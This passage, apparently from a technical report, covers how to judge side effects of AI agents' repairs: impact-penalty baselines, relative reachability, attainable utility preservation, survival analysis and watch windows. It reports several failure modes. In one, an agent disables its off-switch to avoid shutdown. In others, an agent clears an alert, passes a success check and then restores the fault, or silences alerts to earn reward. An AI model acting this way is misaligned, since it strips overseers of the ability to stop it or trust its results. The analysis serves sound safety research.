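Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and r is the reward for the task. The action leads to state sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same step. The function d measures the distance between these two states, and β is the weight given to that distance.

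A penalty is more flexible than a ban. With a suitable β, the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs it needs, but the few seconds saved by walking through the vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. For a repair, r would cover the measured symptom and d would cover everything else that the fix changed.

A baseline can also define harm directly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines an agent's performance as detrimental if it falls below the value that people would have had with no agent deployed. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below that baseline without causing a catastrophe. To express how bad an outcome is, the paper adds a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want.

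### Three possible baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Anyone who compares a graph before and after a fix is using it. But the world also changes for reasons other than the fix. In Sushi, a small simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. If the agent loses points for every departure from the starting state, it takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it. This is *interference*, blocking a change that somebody else is making. An operations agent scored this way would have a reason to roll back another team's planned release during a repair.

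The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes its own good result. In another simulated world, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation on every remaining step. If the agent loses one point per step for the deviation and 15 steps remain, it can avoid most of that loss by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. An operations agent could do something similar by clearing an alert, passing the success check and then restoring the faulty setting.

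*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

The stepwise comparison also shows which action caused the harm. Suppose the fix that made 30 more purchases fail was a restart followed by a configuration change. Over the ten minutes, 60 purchases would fail with neither action, 110 with the restart alone and 90 with both. The restart therefore caused 50 more failures, and the configuration change prevented 20.

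### How to measure the deviation

An obvious measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. But any irreversible action then receives the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

**d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1 ÷ |S|) Σₛ max{ R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 }**

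S is the set of all possible states, |S| is its size, and the sum runs over every state s in S. R(x; s), the *reachability* of s from x, is the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to s and γᵣ is a number between 0 and 1. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state exactly ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ = 1, reachability depends only on whether the agent can get there. Because of the "max", states that have become easier to reach don't reduce the penalty.

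A system described by three true-or-false facts (the service is running, the new setting is in place, and last night's backup exists) has eight possible states. If an agent deletes the backup and nobody can recreate it, the four states in which the backup exists become unreachable, and with γᵣ = 1 the penalty is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Changing the setting has a penalty of 0 because the agent can change it back, and the same would be true of the retry setting in the checkout example.

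Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* uses goals in place of states:

**PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |**

The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, numbered i, each with its own rewards. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward for goal i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Rewards shrink by a factor γ for each step of delay. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

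**R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) ÷ SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)**

R is the reward for the actual task, and λ is a weight like β. Dividing by SCALE keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the extra goals.

The absolute value makes the penalty cover gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that expects people to switch it off can gain a lot of ability by preventing the shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

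The extra goals needn't resemble what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that as few as five were enough. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others, so an action that ruins something useful usually affects many goals.

### Harm that comes later

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects if it compares only the present states. When an agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the agent is taking some other action, and the vase would break with or without that action, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

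The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what follows if the agent then does nothing. One rollout starts from the actual state and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first and survives in the second, so the agent is penalized when it lets go of the vase. Turner and colleagues compared the rollouts at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step, weighting the difference k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, differences 100 or more steps ahead still get about 37% of the total weight.

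Turner and colleagues show how much a rollout can matter with an example about an off-switch. The agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps. Its only extra goal pays one point for each step on which it is still running. The values at step 1 are:

- if it disables the switch, Q = 1 ÷ (1 − γ);
- if it does nothing, Q = γ ÷ (1 − γ), because it can still disable the switch at step 2.

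The two values differ by exactly 1, whatever γ is. With γ = 0.996, the default in the paper's experiments, they are 250 and 249. Disabling the switch looks almost harmless only because the comparison assumes that the agent would otherwise disable it one step later. In an inaction rollout, the agent that does nothing at step 1 also does nothing at step 2 and shuts down. Shutdown is worth 0, so compared with it, disabling the switch has a penalty of 250.

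The same assumption can hide the harm from a retry setting. Allowing three attempts lowered the payment service's guaranteed safe load from 1,500 purchases a second to 500. An evaluator who assumes that somebody will reverse the setting as soon as it matters will estimate almost no loss, but if nobody changes it, the service loses two-thirds of its safe load. The larger estimate is usually more realistic, because few people have a reason to look at the setting once the alert has cleared.

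### When the task requires a harmful action

Rollouts don't solve the problem completely. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent is penalized, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open and the vase would break, so walking away is no worse than the baseline and the agent has no incentive to go back and close the door.

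Repairs often have this structure. An agent may have to stop the nightly backup before repairing a database, and should restart it afterwards. A stepwise penalty would penalize the agent for stopping the backup but would not reduce the penalty when the agent restarts it. Under attainable utility preservation, restarting the backup could even add to the penalty, because it increases what the agent can achieve compared with doing nothing.

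The net-effect sum avoids this because it counts gains as well as losses. If stopping the backup counts as a loss of 50 units and restarting it in time counts as a gain of 50, the total is 0. A general side-effect penalty can't easily do the same, because it is meant to work without information about which changes are good.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper returns to the inaction baseline and rewards the agent for keeping future tasks possible. The extra reward is

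**β · D · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^max(Nᵢ, N′ᵢ)]**

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i. Nᵢ is the number of steps task i would take from the actual state, and N′ᵢ is the number from the baseline state. E is the average over chance events, β is again a weight, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

If a future task takes three steps from the baseline state and five from the actual state, the agent gets a reward of γ⁵ instead of γ³. If the task takes only two steps from the actual state, the agent still gets γ³, so it gains nothing by improving on the baseline. A task that needs the sushi is impossible in the baseline, where the person has eaten it. That task adds nothing to the agent's reward whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to stop the person from eating the sushi.

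This approach encourages the agent to close the door but brings back offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues argue that offsetting is good when it undoes something done only as a means to the task, such as opening the door, and bad when it undoes the task's purpose, such as rescuing the vase. They suggest rewarding the agent at every step where the purpose is still fulfilled.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reply that some tasks have no clear finished state. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being shut down. An operations agent that earned points for each hour without an alert might similarly gain by silencing alerts.

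### What the experiments found

Each of the three baselines fails in one of the examples. The first two columns of results below are from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments, using relative reachability with γᵣ = 0.99. They didn't test the door example, which is a worked argument.

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase off the belt | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
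| Agent never acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent skipped its latest action | Yes | Yes | No |

The outcome also depends on how deviation from the baseline is measured. With γᵣ = 1, relative reachability avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and incurs no penalty. In a world where the agent has to push a box out of its way, the simpler measure of whether the agent could return to the baseline failed with all three baselines. Every push was irreversible, so the agent received the same penalty for moving the box aside as for jamming it in a corner.

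Turner and colleagues tested their method in five small worlds, including one with an off-switch. The full version, with the stepwise baseline, absolute differences and rollouts, behaved well in all five. Each variant that lacked one of these features failed at least one test. The version without rollouts disabled the off-switch, as expected from the arithmetic above.

The future-task approach worked well when Krakovna and colleagues could calculate it exactly. In a puzzle with two boxes that the agent could jam against a wall, an ordinary agent caused two side effects per episode and the future-task agent caused none. An agent using a faster approximation caused 0.53. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the agent using the approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for the ordinary agent.

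These results show that the baselines create the predicted incentives. But the researchers designed the worlds to expose particular failures, and each world has only a few squares and objects. Real systems are far larger. Computing relative reachability exactly requires a value for every pair of states, and a service with 40 on/off settings has about a trillion states.

### Objections to comparing with inaction

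Doing nothing can be disastrous, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of an agent driving on a motorway, where inaction probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that such an agent, if judged against inaction, would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash.

The same problem arises with outages. Suppose 1,000 purchases a minute are failing, and one fix restores them all but charges 50 customers a minute twice. This fix is much better than doing nothing. But if another fix would restore the purchases without double charges, comparing the first one only with doing nothing hides an avoidable harm.

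Penalising an agent for the size of a change can also lead it to choose a more harmful one. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the agent shuts the plant down if the weight is high and produces the toxic waste if it is low. In a repair, writing a million extra log lines changes more data than deleting one customer's record, but is probably much less harmful.

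A rollout that assumes the agent does nothing after an action can make a good action look bad. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps in such a rollout can't prepare to land. An agent upgrading ten servers might take five out of service first, and a rollout from that point would leave the service at half capacity indefinitely. Lindner and colleagues suggest instead simulating what the agent would do next. This would assess a sensible plan more fairly, but the result would depend on the agent finishing what it started.

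*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, considers judging a whole plan over a fixed period, against a baseline in which the agent does nothing during that period. This brings back offsetting within the period, and any harm after it isn't counted. If the period is one day, an agent has a reason to restart the backup it stopped that morning, but also a reason to undo the repair itself before the day ends. A memory alert that returns after 104 hours isn't counted.

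Naiff and Goel still think this may be a desirable compromise, since short-term offsetting is often useful and rarely very harmful. They worry more about an agent reversing old changes, because other people may have made decisions based on those changes. For example, if another team has built its invoicing program around a setting that an agent changed a year ago, restoring the original setting could break the program.

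Chance makes all of these comparisons harder. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Ideally, the agent would be judged against a world where chance events turn out the same way, so that it neither stops the person in that 10% of cases nor breaks the vase itself in the other 90%. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities, an idea from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein. If the vase breaks 10% of the time without the agent and 30% with it, the agent's effect is an increase of 20 percentage points.

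For running services, comparing probabilities is more practical, but it takes many runs because any single run can go well or badly by chance.

### Applying these ideas to language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly considered the effects of language-model agents' actions when evaluating the agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* replaces the baseline state with a list of permitted changes. Its checker takes a copy of the starting data, replays everything the agent wrote, and looks for changes that aren't on the list. Agents made unauthorised changes in 9.4% of runs when the item they had to change stood alone, but in 21.0% when related items were spread across email, calendar and support tickets.

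*ReplayRCA* (2026) comes closer to a stepwise baseline. It restores the state before one of the agent's actions, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. It also replays the original action from the same point as a control, because a language model may behave differently on a second attempt. If the task succeeds in seven of ten runs with the new action and four of ten with the old one, the new action accounts for three successes in ten. Without the control, all seven might be attributed to it. The method works because the test environment is deterministic and can be restored exactly. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) similarly tries alternative actions from a saved state and uses the results to train a controller that tells an agent when to act and when to step back.

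*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty by having other models score how far each proposed action departs from a cautious default. The method assumes that this default is harmless, but during an outage there may be no such default.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates a related quantity, *empowerment*, which is how much an agent can influence its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a loss of empowerment would be a poor measure of side effects, because an agent that destroyed the sushi and put a vase in its place might have the same overall influence as before.

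A language model could also predict the rollouts when no simulator exists, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested such predictions from four models on digital work and household tasks. The predictions were unreliable for safety-critical risks, especially further ahead, and relying on them more didn't consistently make agents safer. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that errors accumulate in simulated futures and that models misjudge the effects of actions nobody took, which a baseline has to estimate. In the board game Diplomacy, plans looked more successful in the language model's simulation than they were in the real game. Fine-tuned models judged untaken actions much better when given the other players' future moves, but an agent repairing a shared service rarely has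 that information about other teams.

### Choosing a baseline for a real fix

An evaluator without an exact simulator can still compare the outcome with several plausible baselines and see whether the verdict changes. In the earlier example of the leaking service, memory use grows by 50 MB an hour from 2 GB towards the 8 GB limit. An agent restarts the service when the alert fires, and nobody does anything more.

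| Compared with | What happens in the baseline | Verdict on the agent's restart |
|---|---|---|
| The moment of the alert | Memory use is 7.2 GB | Success, because memory use is now 2 GB |
| Nobody responds | Memory is full after 16 hours | Success, because it now takes 120 hours |
| An engineer restarts the service and goes back to bed | Memory is full after 120 hours | No difference to the service, and the engineer got some sleep |
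| An engineer restarts the service and repairs the leak the next day | Memory never fills up | Harm, because the leak is still there |

The harm from masking appears only in the last row. Having an agent that does nothing is different from having no agent, because without an agent the alert would have woken somebody. Krakovna and colleagues mentioned this distinction in 2018, but it hardly mattered in their simulated worlds, where no engineer was waiting to take over. For a real service, the relevant baseline is usually what the organisation would have done without the agent.

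Old incident records can help estimate that. If engineers traced the cause after three of the last ten similar alerts, the baseline is a mixture of the last two rows, and by restarting, the agent gave up roughly a 30% chance of a lasting repair. That loss has to be weighed against the nights of sleep the restart saved. The records are only a rough guide, because engineers may have investigated mainly the most worrying alerts. A later section covers the larger problem of estimating the missing comparison from data on live systems.

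If a test copy of the system exists, the evaluator can run it several times with the fix and several times without, under the same faults and traffic. The test needs to include the conditions that matter, such as a fault in the payment service when the fix is a retry setting. Repeating the runs with a competent alternative, such as the same setting with a cap on retries, also helps, because a fix can be much better than nothing and still be the wrong choice.

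Two simpler checks need no simulation. The first compares everything the agent changed temporarily, such as a stopped backup or a disabled alarm, with its starting state when the repair ends. The starting state is a good baseline for these things because they were supposed to return to it, although it is a poor one for the service as a whole. The second, in the spirit of attainable utility preservation, tests whether the organisation still has a short list of abilities it wants to keep. The list might cover restoring yesterday's data, reversing the latest release and handling the year's busiest hour. The retry setting would fail the busiest-hour test on the day of the change if that hour brings more traffic than the payment service can safely take with three attempts per purchase.

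## How long should a fix be watched?

Even a good baseline doesn't help if the comparison ends before the harm begins. Delays range from seconds to years, so no single evaluation window suits every fix. But an evaluator can estimate how much harm a given window will miss, and short windows often miss most of it.

### What share of harms a window catches

Suppose a fix will do harm at some point, and let T be the delay before the harm appears. A window of length W catches the harm if T is no longer than W, so the chance of catching it is

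**F(W) = P(T ≤ W)**

Sometimes the mechanism determines the delay almost exactly. The memory leak in the earlier example sets off its alert again 104 hours after the restart, so a four-day window misses it and a five-day window catches it. More often, an evaluator has only a rough idea of the average delay. A simple model for that case is the exponential distribution, in which harm that hasn't yet appeared is equally likely to appear on any given day. If the average delay is m, then

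**F(W) = 1 − e^(−W/m)**

The table uses an average delay of 30 days. The last column gives the chance that a fix is harmful if nothing has gone wrong by the end of the window, assuming that 10% of all fixes are harmful.

| Window | Share of harms caught | Chance that a quiet fix is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| 7 days | 20.8% | 8.1% |
| 30 days | 63.2% | 3.9% |
| 90 days | 95.0% | 0.6% |

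Seeing no harm on the first day is almost no evidence that a fix is safe. The average delay is 30 days, but watching for 30 days still misses more than a third of the harms. Catching 95% of them requires watching for about three times the average delay, and catching 99% requires about 4.6 times.

### What 300 quiet fixes prove

Suppose an agent has made 300 fixes and none has done visible harm. If a share p of fixes did visible harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n fixes would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After 300 fixes with no visible harm, we can be 95% confident that the rate of visible harm is below 3/300, or 1%.

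That bound covers only harms that appear within the window. If the team watched each fix for seven days and the average delay is 30 days, 20.8% of harms would have appeared in time. The bound on the true rate is therefore 1% ÷ 0.208, or about 4.8%. With a one-day window, it is about 30%. To restore the 1% bound with a seven-day window, the team would need about 1,440 quiet fixes.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study that reports no harm looked for it, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. Thoroughness matters here too, because the bound doubles to 9.6% if the team's checks notice only half of the harms that appear within seven days. The bound also depends on the assumed average delay, which is often a guess. If the average is 60 days, 11% of harms appear within seven days, and the bound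 is about 9% even with checks that notice every harm that appears in that time.

### Fixes that are too recent to judge

When a team estimates delays from its own records, many of the fixes will be recent. A fix with no observed harm after ten days may still cause harm on day 11. Statisticians call such a record *censored* because it shows only that the delay is longer than ten days.

Suppose a company wants to know how many of its agent's last 100 fixes do harm within 30 days. Five did harm in their first ten days. Of the other 95, 40 are only ten days old. The remaining 55 have been in place for 30 days, and 11 of them did harm between day 10 and day 30. Reporting this as 16 harmful fixes out of 100 treats the 40 recent fixes as safe for all 30 days.

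A *survival curve* avoids this mistake by using each fix only for as long as somebody has watched it. In the example, 95% of fixes got through the first ten days, and 80% of those with a longer record got through the next 20. The share that survives 30 days is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, so the estimated rate of harm is 24% instead of 16%. The general formula, known as the Kaplan–Meier estimator, is

**S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ)**

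where the product runs over every time up to t at which a fix did harm, dᵢ is the number that did harm at that time, and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before it.

The estimate assumes that fixes with short records are otherwise like the rest. This assumption fails if engineers tend to undo the fixes they distrust, because the most dangerous ones then leave the sample early and the curve looks too good. It also fails if the company gave the agent a new model last week, because the newest fixes then come from a different model than the older ones. The curve can't extend beyond the age of the oldest fix. If it is flat from day 60 to day 90, the remaining fixes may be safe, or they may cause harm that won't appear until the year-end accounts are run.

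### How long real defects stay hidden

The best data on long delays concern security vulnerabilities. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long vulnerabilities lasted in 11 open-source projects, from the change that introduced each one to the change that removed it. The average was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was 1,078 days. Project averages ranged from 758 days for the browser Chromium to 3,169 for the network tool tcpdump. The exponential model fits these data well up to about 5,000 days. Under that model, using the overall average, watching for 30 days would catch 2% of the vulnerabilities and watching for a year would catch 22%.

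Individual estimates in the study can easily be off by two or three years, so only the averages are reliable. The study also covers only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found. Most importantly, a vulnerability does no harm until somebody exploits it, so the time to discovery is not necessarily the time to damage.

Ordinary bugs come to light sooner. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed about 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, using tags in which developers name the change that caused a bug. Bugs took an average of 2.1 years to come to light, with a median of 0.7 years. Race conditions took 5.1 years on average.

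The exponential model fits these bugs poorly. With an average of 2.1 years, it predicts that developers would find 38% of the bugs within a year and that 0.9% would last more than ten years. The actual figures are 57% and 4.2%. A mixture of bugs that are found quickly and bugs that take very long to find would produce this pattern. An evaluator who estimates the average from the first few months of data will therefore underestimate how many bugs last for years.

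Qu's figures also show how hard it is to measure a trend. Bugs introduced in 2010 took 9.9 years to find on average, and those introduced in 2022 took 0.8 years. Qu warns that this comparison is censored, since a bug from 2022 can't have a ten-year delay yet, and prefers the share found within one year. That share rose from 0% to 69%, which Qu considers real progress. But developers probably did find some of the 2010 bugs within a year and rarely used the tags then, so those quick fixes are missing from the data.

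These studies cover every kind of change, and there is less evidence specifically about fixes. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) summarises a study of JavaScript projects in which vulnerabilities often entered the code during maintenance such as bug fixing and lasted 511 days on average. In 90% of the projects, at least some of the changes that fixed a vulnerability introduced a new one. One such fix was enough for a project to be counted, so the 90% is not the share of fixes that introduced a vulnerability.

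Faulty security patches are discovered much faster. In *Microsoft and Security*, a mailing-list post about a study from 2002, Shostack reports that vendors eventually replaced about one patch in six, mostly within about 30 days. Watching a patch for a month is therefore reasonable for catching harms that people notice at once, such as crashes, but nearly useless for catching harms that may go unnoticed for years, such as a new security hole.

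### How long companies wait between release stages

Companies that release software in stages usually wait hours after each stage. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, first puts a change on a single machine or similar unit, which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in its area (AWS, 2021). It then extends the change through one region, and later through groups of regions. After each stage, AWS pauses for a *bake time*, during which the system restores the previous version if an alarm fires.

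A typical change at AWS waits at least an hour after each single-machine stage, at least 12 hours after the first region, and at least two to four hours after each later group of regions. It reaches every region in four or five business days. AWS uses these waits mainly to stop a bad change from reaching several regions at once, and they should work well for harm that appears within hours. But if harms took 30 days to appear on average, less than 2% of them would appear during the 12-hour wait. A new leak as slow as the one in the earlier example would set off its alert after 104 hours, when the change might already be running in most regions.

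AWS also considers how much the new code is used during the wait. The first region has little traffic, which limits the damage a faulty change can do. The second has heavy traffic, so customers are likely to use every part of the new code. Some waits also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a particular type. If all 100 succeed, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such requests fail. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 would still have about a 90% chance of not appearing in those 100 requests.

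### Time passed and conditions met

*Exposure* is the amount of relevant use or stress a fix has met, and it can be tiny even after a long time. In August 2006, a Linux developer fixed a deadlock, in which processes wait for each other forever, in code that lists network connections. Qu describes how the fix removed a line that released an object after use, so in one rare case the system never freed the object. Over time, this could leak memory and stop the system from shutting down containers, the isolated environments in which many services now run. Developers found the problem 19 years later, although running the right test in a loop can reproduce it in about 20 minutes.

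If a team watches a fix for a set number of days, chance determines which conditions occur in that time. Suppose an agent's fix would fail only under one of the conditions below, and the team watches it for seven days starting at a random time.

| Condition | Chance that seven days include it | How to create it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly backup | 100% | Start a backup |
| Month end | About 23% | Run the month-end jobs on a copy of the data |
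| Failover, once a quarter | About 8% | Switch a test system to its standby |
| Payment-service fault, twice a year | About 4% | Make half of the payment calls fail in a test system |
| Busiest day of the year | About 2% | Replay that day's traffic |

A better approach is to list the conditions before the release, mark each one when it occurs, and stop watching when all of them have occurred. The team can create the rare conditions in a test system, which can take an afternoon instead of months of waiting.

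One occurrence isn't always enough. If a harmful fix fails in 30% of failovers, a single failover will probably go well, and a team would need nine to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. At one failover per quarter, that takes more than two years. A failure can also require a combination of conditions, as in the Microsoft outage of November 2026, when extra load and missing capacity together triggered the July defect. A team can't test every combination, but it can test the likely ones, such as a failover at peak traffic.

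Creating a condition works only if the test system resembles the real one in the ways that matter and the team thinks of the condition. Someone in 2006 would have had little reason to test container shutdown, because few people used containers. Watching for longer can still catch problems caused by conditions nobody thought of, so the list should also include a minimum number of days.

### What a long window costs

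A team can *hold* a fix, keeping it from most users until the window closes, or release it to everyone and keep *watching*. Holding limits the damage if the fix is bad, but it leaves most users with the original fault. If 5% of purchases are failing, holding a good fix for a week means those users' purchases keep failing at that rate for another week.

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) points out that applying a security patch too soon risks installing a faulty one, while waiting too long risks an attack. According to LWN's *When should one apply security patches?* (2002), the paper advises patching after either 10 or 30 days, though LWN notes that the calculation changes once attackers are exploiting the vulnerability.

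The trade-off can be written as a small model. Suppose one patch in six is faulty, the publisher discovers and withdraws a faulty patch after ten days on average, and an attack has a chance a of happening on each day without the patch. If a faulty patch and an attack are equally costly, the expected cost of installing the patch on day d is roughly

**a·d + (1/6)·e^(−d/10)**

It is best to wait about 12 days before patching if the daily risk of attack is 0.5%, and to patch immediately if it is 2%. Only the one-in-six figure comes from real patches, and those are more than 20 years old. Attackers can also act much faster now, which favours shorter waits.

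This kind of waiting works only because other people install the patch first and report problems. If an agent repairs a company's own code, nobody else is running it, so holding the repair for ten days without running it reveals nothing. The company has to run it somewhere, such as on one machine or in a test system. For urgent changes, AWS shortens the waits but keeps the stages. It requires its most senior engineers to review the change, keeps other changes to a minimum, and has people watch the release.

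Watching a fix after release doesn't delay it, but the watching becomes less informative as time passes. Suppose a fix could affect five systems, each averaging 0.1 unrelated incidents a week. The team would expect half an incident in the first week and six over 12 weeks. Any total from 2 to 11 would be unremarkable over the longer period, so one more incident caused by the fix wouldn't stand out. A team that watches for longer therefore needs a better way to link incidents to the fix.

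Side effects discovered late are also harder to act on, as Microsoft's engineers found in the November outage. Undoing a fix after a week may mean restoring one old setting, but after six months other teams may have built on it, and the previous version may no longer work with the rest of the system.

### Can early signs replace waiting?

There is no need to wait for the later harm if something that can be measured now reliably predicts it. For example, measuring the leaking service's memory growth for a few hours is enough to predict the alert on the fifth day.

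*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) provides a general method for estimating effects that take years to observe, such as the effect of job training on lifetime earnings. The method combines several short-term measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome, called the *surrogate index*. In a Californian job-training experiment, employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years.

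For fixes, the method would start with old records that contain both early measurements and later incidents. Suppose 10% of past fixes with rising error rates on the first day led to an incident within 90 days, compared with 2% of the others. If error rates rise on the first day after 30% of an agent's new fixes and 10% of engineers' new fixes, the predicted incident rates are 4.4% for the agent and 2.8% for the engineers. This gives an estimated difference of 1.6 percentage points without a 90-day wait.

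The method depends on three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out:

- The comparison is fair, for example because chance decides whether the agent or an engineer handles an incident.
- *Surrogacy*: among systems with the same early measurements and the same background, those with the agent's fix and those without it have the same later outcomes on average.
- *Comparability*: early measurements predict later outcomes in the same way in the old records and in the new cases.

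The retry setting in the checkout example breaks the surrogacy assumption. On an ordinary day, versions with and without a cap on retries have almost identical failure rates and traffic, but only the uncapped version can triple the load during a payment fault. No index built from ordinary days' data could distinguish the two, however many measurements it combined.

An early sign can also predict harm without being part of its cause. Well-staffed teams may have both fewer early errors and fewer later outages, so early errors would predict outages even if suppressing the errors prevented no outages. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden common causes, such as staffing here, can produce a *surrogate paradox*, in which a change improves the short-term measure but worsens the long-term outcome. *Many Hands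 Make Light Work* (2026) relaxes the surrogacy and comparability assumptions by using averages from many past experiments, but its method typically needs far more experiments than there are short-term measurements. Few teams have that many fixes with long, carefully recorded follow-up.

#### Evidence from online experiments

Online platforms have the most practice at judging long-term effects from short tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts, most of them from 15 platforms. Experiments on these platforms typically last three days to three months. The experts largely agreed that a change that looks good in the short run rarely turns out bad in the long run. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

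There are exceptions. Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Teams also tend to stop experiments with very bad early results, so there is less evidence about how the effects of harmful changes develop over time.

The 95% figure gives only weak reassurance about repairs. An experiment on a streaming service measures how millions of people respond to a change they encounter every day. A latent defect may have no effect until a failover and then affect everyone, so watching for two months without a failover would reveal no more than watching for two weeks. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even for checking whether an early sign works.

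They also warn that an early sign can become less reliable once people start to aim for it. Activity after seven days may predict activity after 60 days, but a team that sends everyone a notification on day seven raises activity that day without necessarily changing activity at day 60. Training an agent to produce low error rates on the first day could likewise weaken the link between those error rates and later incidents.

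#### When the measured symptom improved and deaths rose

In a well-known case from medicine, an early sign of success was misleading. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether this saved lives. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the drugs did suppress the extra beats. But in 1989 researchers stopped giving two of them, flecainide and encainide, because too many patients taking them were dying.

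In the final figures for those two drugs, 63 of 755 patients taking them (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991). The drugs apparently affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats didn't capture, so the count was a poor substitute for measuring survival.

Watching the same measure for longer would not have helped, because the extra beats would have stayed suppressed. A doctor without a comparison group might not have noticed the increase in deaths, since some patients die after a heart attack anyway. The researchers found the harm because they counted deaths directly and had a placebo group. The equivalent for an agent's fix is to track the outcomes people care about, such as completed purchases and correct charges, as well as the alert that prompted the fix.

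### Choosing a window

A team can decide week by week. It should keep watching a fix as long as

**(chance that harm first appears next week) × (loss avoided by catching it then) > (cost of watching for another week)**

The delay determines how quickly the first term falls. The second term depends on severity and reversibility, because catching harm saves a lot only if the harm is serious and someone can still stop or undo it.

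This example uses the earlier figures, with 10% of fixes harmful and an average delay of 30 days, and assumes that a week of watching costs $200. The chance that harm appears in the first week is 2.1%. After seven weeks with no sign of harm, the chance that it appears in the eighth is 0.44%.

| Loss avoided by catching the harm | Value of watching in the first week | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $104 | Ordinary alarms are enough from the start |
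| $50,000 | $1,040 | After 8 weeks |
| $500,000 | $10,400 | After 18 weeks |

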